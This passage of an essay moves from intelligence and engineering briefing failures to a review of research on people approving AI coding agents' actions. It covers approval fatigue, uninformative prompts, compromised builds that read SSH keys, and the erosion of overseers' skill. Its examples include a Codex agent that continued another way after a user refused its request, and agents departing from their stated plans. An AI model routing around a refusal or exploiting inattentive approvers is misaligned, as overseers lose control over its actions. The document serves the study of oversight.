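The opening paragraph of the Iraq Estimate states without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and the agencies listed this among their high-confidence judgements. The claim was wrong, so even a president who read every page, caveats included, would have been misinformed.

*Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the report by the WMD Commission, an American presidential inquiry, places much of the blame on how the agencies gathered and analysed intelligence before anyone wrote a summary. They had collected little, tested their sources badly, and let a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption. Analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as further proof of concealment. The Commission also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence supported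 their inferences. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports a similar finding by the Senate committee that the Estimate contained many qualifiers, but the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties behind its judgements.

An agent can therefore say "probably" in every sentence and still not tell the manager why it is unsure. "The margin is 40 megavars if one sensor is right, and nobody has tested that sensor since March" is more useful than "The margin is probably 40 megavars" because it gives the manager something to check.

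The WMD Commission directed some of its strongest criticism at the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles sent to the president each morning. The articles had little space to express doubt, and their headlines had none. Repeated reports on one subject also seemed to confirm the same conclusion, even when they all came from a single source. This is Goldman's problem of the guru's followers, spread over several weeks. A manager who receives five warnings about one substation might likewise not realise that all five depend on the same sensor.

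The Estimate ran to about 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. The inquiry concluded that this encouraged people to read only the Key Judgments, while the document's thickness suggested that plenty of evidence supported them.

Politics makes it difficult to treat the white paper as a simple case of compression. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments. But Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had requested the Estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the Senate committee concluded in 2008 that available intelligence did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraqi weapons. Some caveats may have been cut to save space and others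 to strengthen the case for war, but the texts alone don't show which.

### The foam that hit Columbia

Engineers can fail to get a warning across in much the same way. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results on slides. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report includes an analysis of one of these slides, written by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information.

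The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers had used the program Crater to predict how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. In tests, Crater had tended to predict more damage than occurred. The important qualification was in small type at the bottom of the slide: the tests had used pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit the wing was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The tests therefore gave little reason to believe that Crater would overestimate the damage this time.

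Even if every line on the slide was true, its layout steered readers by putting the reassuring fact in the title and the fact that undermined it at the bottom. Tufte also noted that "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times with several different meanings. The Board found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the astronauts' lives. It also described how explanations and supporting details are lost as information passes from engineers to middle managers and then to senior ones.

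A better slide might not have saved the crew, because the slide was about tiles and the fatal damage was to a panel of a different material on the wing's leading edge. Engineers had also asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. In the Board's account, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers would normally require proof that it was safe. The analysts working on Iraq had reversed the burden of proof in a similar way. A duty manager who refuses the cut unless the agent proves that a collapse is coming has also decided in advance what to do when nobody knows whether it is.

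### What failures leave out

Investigators write long reports on disasters and very few on decisions that went well. Suppose half of all briefings contain a phrase as vague as "fair chance", and such phrases do no harm. Someone who studies the briefings before ten disasters will still find such a phrase in about five of them. To learn whether vague wording makes a disaster more likely, a researcher would also need the briefings that preceded good decisions. Knowing the outcome also makes warnings easier to spot, and the WMD Commission calls hindsight an occupational hazard of inquiries like its own.

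These decision-makers were also much better placed to understand a briefing than the duty manager. Kennedy and Powell had expert staff who could question it, and they knew what an invasion or a stockpile was. They mostly lacked facts, time, or the analysts' view of how likely something was. These cases are therefore of little help in working out how to explain a decision to someone who has never heard of reactive power.

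Being able to ask questions didn't always help, however. Before his speech to the United Nations, Powell was trying to remove doubtful information from it. Intelligence officials had by then developed serious doubts about "Curveball", the source of virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. According to the Commission, those doubts never reached Powell. The people he could question were not always the ones who knew about the problems. An AI agent that reports directly to its overseer has fewer intermediaries who might fail to pass on a warning, but a team of agents that pass summaries to one another would have the same problem.

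### Fixed terms, dissent and questions

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, made a chart giving five phrases a numerical meaning. They had tried 11 at first, but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They wanted analysts to use "possible" without an adjective or odds, and only to mean that something important was neither certain nor ruled out. Some colleagues liked the chart and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of everyone accepting a single vocabulary.

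Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis at American intelligence agencies, including a scale of seven levels of likelihood. It dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015.

| Kent's chart | Range | Directive 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
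| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An analyst who puts an event at 90% may call it "almost certain" on Kent's chart but not under the directive, so to understand such terms, readers need to know which scale the analyst is using.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. One can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An agent might also put the chance of a collapse at 50% because it has almost no information. The manager should probably spend the next five minutes differently in each case, since more information could change only the second estimate.

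Analysts must also distinguish what they know from what they infer. Kent describes a briefing officer who reports that a country has a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country will probably extend it. A camera had recorded the runway. The airfield's purpose was an inference from the aircraft and buildings, and the extension was a guess about a decision the country might not have made yet. The failed line, the margin of 40 megavars and the risk that another line will fail differ in a similar way in the grid agent's message, although the agent can state all three with the same confidence in one paragraph.

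A word can suggest the wrong decision even when the range of probabilities it covers is fixed. Kent saw that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would sound much more negative than the writer intended. If the cut is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collapse is above 10%, a manager should approve it at every probability that Directive 203 calls "unlikely", yet someone who reads that a collapse is unlikely may well refuse. The agent would do better to include the threshold by saying, "We put the chance of a collapse at 30%, and the cut is worthwhile above 10%." The manager would have to set the threshold, or at least agree to it beforehand, because it depends on how much weight they give to the harm in the district.

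Recording dissent helps readers see disagreement that a compromise phrase would hide. If Kent's board had printed its range of 20% to 80%, the State Department would have learned more than from any single phrase. In 2002, the dissenters on Iraq's nuclear programme had a strong case. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department's technical experts considered the tubes poorly suited for this. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted this view and thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets. Inspectors later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

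The classified Estimate gave the bureau's dissent in full, but the mistaken majority view still prevailed. Part of the difficulty was that the phrase "most agencies" reflected only a count. An official quoted in the inquiry complained that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even where one of them clearly knew more. A dissent is therefore more useful with a note on who has the relevant expertise. If the grid agent and a conventional stability program disagree, the manager needs to know which uses the newer map of the grid, because the number of systems on each side is little guide to which is right.

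As a further safeguard, briefers for the President's Daily Brief can take a policymaker's question back to the analysts and return with an answer. The questions show analysts what readers misunderstood, as the State Department's question about "serious possibility" did, and analysts rarely get this information otherwise. But the agencies often sent out the answers in the same format as ordinary briefs, so one official's strong interest in a subject could produce many reports, which other readers might take as a sign that the subject was important.

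Caveats also need to stay attached to the claims they qualify. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The staff feared that somebody would separate the tables from the warnings in the text, so they printed a warning across the tables in red. On the grid, a forwarded screenshot can also leave out a caveat. If the agent's figure of 40 megavars depends on an untested sensor, the warning should be in the same sentence as the number.

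### Experiments with numbers

Kent's supporters wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested a modern version of this with 924 participants. One group could open a table of Directive 203's terms in a new window, a second could see a phrase's range by moving the mouse over it, a third saw the range in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", and a control group had no guidance. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, so a glossary in the grid company's manual would probably do little. People's interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time in the control group and 66% of the time with brackets, which still left a third outside the intended range.

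Some analysts worry that precise numbers could make decision-makers reckless by giving guesses a scientific appearance. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information when the assessments in a scenario were numerical instead of verbal. This counts against the worry, but it doesn't show that numbers improve decisions, since a more cautious duty manager may refuse good cuts along with bad ones.

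Friedman and colleagues also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, as analysts do, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among those who were worst at the task. The researchers suggest that training might correct this.

Language models may also use words for probability differently from their readers. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the numbers that models and people attach to expressions such as "probably not". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some expressions but not on others. Kent discovered that his colleagues disagreed by asking each of them for a number, and a grid company could ask its agent and its managers for theirs before the first hot evening.

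## What is observed when people approve the actions of deployed AI agents

Software developers already answer permission requests from AI agents many times a day. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and they usually ask for permission before at least some of these steps. Developers know their subject far better than the duty manager knows voltage stability, so their approvals should be a fairly favourable test of whether asking permission works.

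### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to the actions. Anthropic published these explanations in support of auto mode, which has an AI model screen actions instead of the user, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual review.

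The approval rate alone can't show whether anyone was paying attention. In our own example, two users each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 25 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The attentive user approves harmless requests about 83 percentage points more often than harmful ones, compared with less than one point for the inattentive user. Telling the two users apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or agents may have started making fewer bad requests.

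Anthropic also says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If independent tests confirm this, a person who clicks through routine commands adds little safety that software couldn't provide.

### Commands that hide their effects

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all the reports and reviewed its work.

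The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the action went through on automatic approval, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows everything without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. (By subtraction, six reports had both problems.)

One such prompt was a request for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a command that runs the program in the file `setup.py`. Developers often use a file of that name to install software, so the request looks routine. But the program could also delete documents or send passwords to a stranger. The prompt doesn't show what is in the file, so the user's answer can't depend on whether it is harmless or malicious.

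The agent may not know what its command will do either. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a program. If the program relies on a library that an attacker has altered, the command can also read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. An honest agent that hasn't inspected the library would describe the command as a routine build. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Better wording wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the agent would first have had to find out what its command did.

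Longer approval prompts aren't necessarily clearer. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a chain of several commands and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which changes files in place. A user who accepted because this edit was harmless might also be allowing later edits to other files.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent run commands without asking but keeps its changes provisional until the user has seen a list of the affected files and accepted them. YoloFS asks for permission before actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret. Most developers can answer "Read the SSH key?" without working out what a command does. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, though the user could still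 reject them. These figures measure the agents' performance, not how well people judge a list of changes. The grid agent can't make a power cut provisional, and the closest alternative is to show the manager the results of a simulated cut.

Public reports can show how approval fails, but not how often. People write about a wiped drive but seldom about a request they sensibly refused, so 105 out of 290 does not measure the share of approvals that go wrong.

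### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
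| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

These developers volunteered and described their own habits, so they are probably less careful than they reported. Still, their answers suggest that they look closely at requests that seem dangerous or strange, rather than approving everything blindly. This works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and a command like `python3 setup.py` can do harm while looking routine.

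An agent can leak a password by reading it and passing it on, and leaks made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were nevertheless more willing to grant read-only access, which seems low-risk because the agent changes nothing. Most respondents would never knowingly grant access to sensitive data, but they can apply that rule only if the request shows that the data is sensitive.

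Having people set rules in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan (2026) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that people wrote blocked fewer actions that overstepped the agent's task than either having people approve or reject each action or leaving the decision to an AI model. People had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

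A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusal. If the duty manager refuses to cut off the hospital district, the agent needs to know whether they object to cutting power to that district or to any power cut.

Dhanorkar and colleagues looked beyond individual prompts in interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. This may be because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, so other workplaces may differ.

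When reviewing the result, many developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done. A plan is much easier to read than the code, but an agent can depart from it. Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One said of an unfamiliar software library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had read every line, and the lines "looked legit", but much like the duty manager, they could read everything without being able to judge it.

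### Whether reviewers agree on what is risky

Even people who understand a command perfectly may disagree about whether to allow it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured such disagreement on 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately including many hard cases. Three reviewers labelled each action as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Turan compared their labels using Fleiss' kappa, which is

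κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The reviewers' agreement was 0.52, usually described as moderate, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

However, these reviewers were language models told to play three characters. Turan presents them as a stand-in for people, but their disagreement partly reflects the characters they were given, so 0.52 doesn't measure how far human overseers agree. The disagreement does illustrate why approvals are hard to score. Whether an agent should install a new software package without asking depends partly on how much risk the owner accepts, and a better description of the package wouldn't settle that.

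Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20%. If the reviewer sees every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If the software sends only the riskiest 64% to the reviewer and allows the rest, 42% get through, even though some of those it allows are dangerous. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed rate of tiring. Nobody fitted that rate to real people. The simulation shows how more oversight could make a system less safe, but the level of oversight at which this would happen is unknown.

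### Three causes of an empty approval

An approval is meaningless if the person would have given it regardless of the facts. This can happen because the person gets too many requests, because the request leaves out the consequences, or because the person couldn't have assessed the request even with unlimited time. Each cause needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What would help | Evidence from coding agents |
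|---|---|---|
| Too many queries | Asking less often | A third of survey respondents say they have become less careful; 80 reports involve automatic approval |
| The query omits the consequences | Finding out the effects and showing them | 31 reports involve uninformative prompts |
| The person lacks the knowledge to assess it | Teaching, checkable claims or a different overseer | A few interviewees describe trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects |

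Anthropic's approval rate can't be used to tell these causes apart, because a click is logged the same way whatever the reason for it. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected only partly separate the first two. Someone in YOLO mode never saw the prompt, so nobody knows whether it would have been useful to them. The causes can also reinforce each other, since people have little reason to keep reading prompts that never contain much information. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to always allow.

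The `setup.py` request belongs mostly to the second cause, since a competent developer with ten minutes could open and read the file. The developer who was new to Go had already read everything, so showing them more would not have helped. None of these studies measures how often approvers read everything and still cannot follow the request. This problem matters most for the duty manager, who might get two queries in an evening and has no reason to be tired of them.

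An experiment could separate the causes of mistaken approvals by giving people the same harmful request under different conditions. The request could come third or three-hundredth that day, with or without a list of its effects, and with or without a time limit. Someone who approves it when it comes third, with its effects listed and no time limit, probably lacks the knowledge to judge it.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

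Developers who understand their agents' work today might not in five years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over the work, the person gets less practice at it and loses track of what is going on. They then struggle to intervene in the rare emergency, when the agent most needs correcting. Newcomers may never learn the skill.

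Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, tired overseers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make it even easier to approve actions without thinking.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. Its central mechanism comes from research on older automation, particularly Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Later research added the finding that operators who only monitor a system lose awareness of its state. To extend the mechanism to AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of chatbots, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from supervising an agent. Their evidence on agents comes largely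 from developers' own accounts and from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which took place only once and so couldn't measure a decline.

We think the argument is plausible for people who used to do the work themselves, such as a grid engineer who stops running stability studies. It applies less to the duty manager, who has no engineering skill to lose.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the makers of agents and the organisations that use them:

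- Agents could ask overseers to record their own view before seeing the recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind.
- They could work freely within agreed limits and present related actions for review as a batch, after software has checked whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Organisations could track whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as often, and plant known errors to see who catches them.
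- Overseers could take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- Someone other than the person who benefits from the agent's work could do the approving.

Some of these proposals have uncertain effects. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, asking people for their own answer first didn't reduce over-reliance. Extra questions would add to the load on someone who already faces hundreds of prompts, so they make sense only if the agent asks less often. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that employers could use the monitoring of overseers as surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

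They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while following a plan with many steps. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting may be harder. Studies that follow the same overseers over several years would be better evidence of whether people adapt.

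### From approving each step to interrupting

Some evidence suggests that users adapt their oversight as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, based on millions of interactions according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% among those with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

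A hopeful interpretation is that experienced users stop checking every step and save their attention for when something looks wrong. This would answer part of Mitchell and colleagues' worry, because someone who interrupts at the right moment is still in control. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% likewise said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary.

The rise in interruptions could also have a less encouraging explanation. A user who approves each step can object by refusing a request. Once they turn the requests off, they can object only by interrupting, so the same number of objections would show up as more interruptions. The logs also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or what they missed. According to a passage from the study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some users may simply be changing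 a default setting because they prefer more independence.

The figures on automatic approval in MarketNews' *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used the product heavily for only a few months. The data therefore couldn't show a loss of skill over several years. People who disliked or distrusted the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody changed their mind.

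Interrupting works best when harm builds up slowly. A developer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program and restore the earlier version, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reacts. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered. The duty manager could interrupt a long plan to restore power district by district, but would need to judge the first cut before it happened.

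### When an agent should ask

Experts from several countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended a mixture of approval and monitoring. They accepted that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and asked for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Agents should be able to pause at these points and request input, giving reviewers explanations they can understand instead of opaque logs. Developers may relax the requirements as an agent's record shows it is reliable.

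Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that each prompt state whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings where they can't. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may have clicked because they were tired or rushed. An agent's record of approved requests is therefore poor evidence that it needs less supervision. A record of how its actions turned out would be better evidence, though it might not apply to unusual decisions.

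To choose when to ask, an agent also needs the knowledge that the prompts lack. An agent that doesn't know what `setup.py` contains can't tell whether running it is reversible, so it would have to inspect the file or treat the command as risky. On the grid, the agent might class a twenty-minute power cut as reversible because it can switch the district back on, but the duty manager, who knows that the hospital's generator is away for repair, would class it differently.
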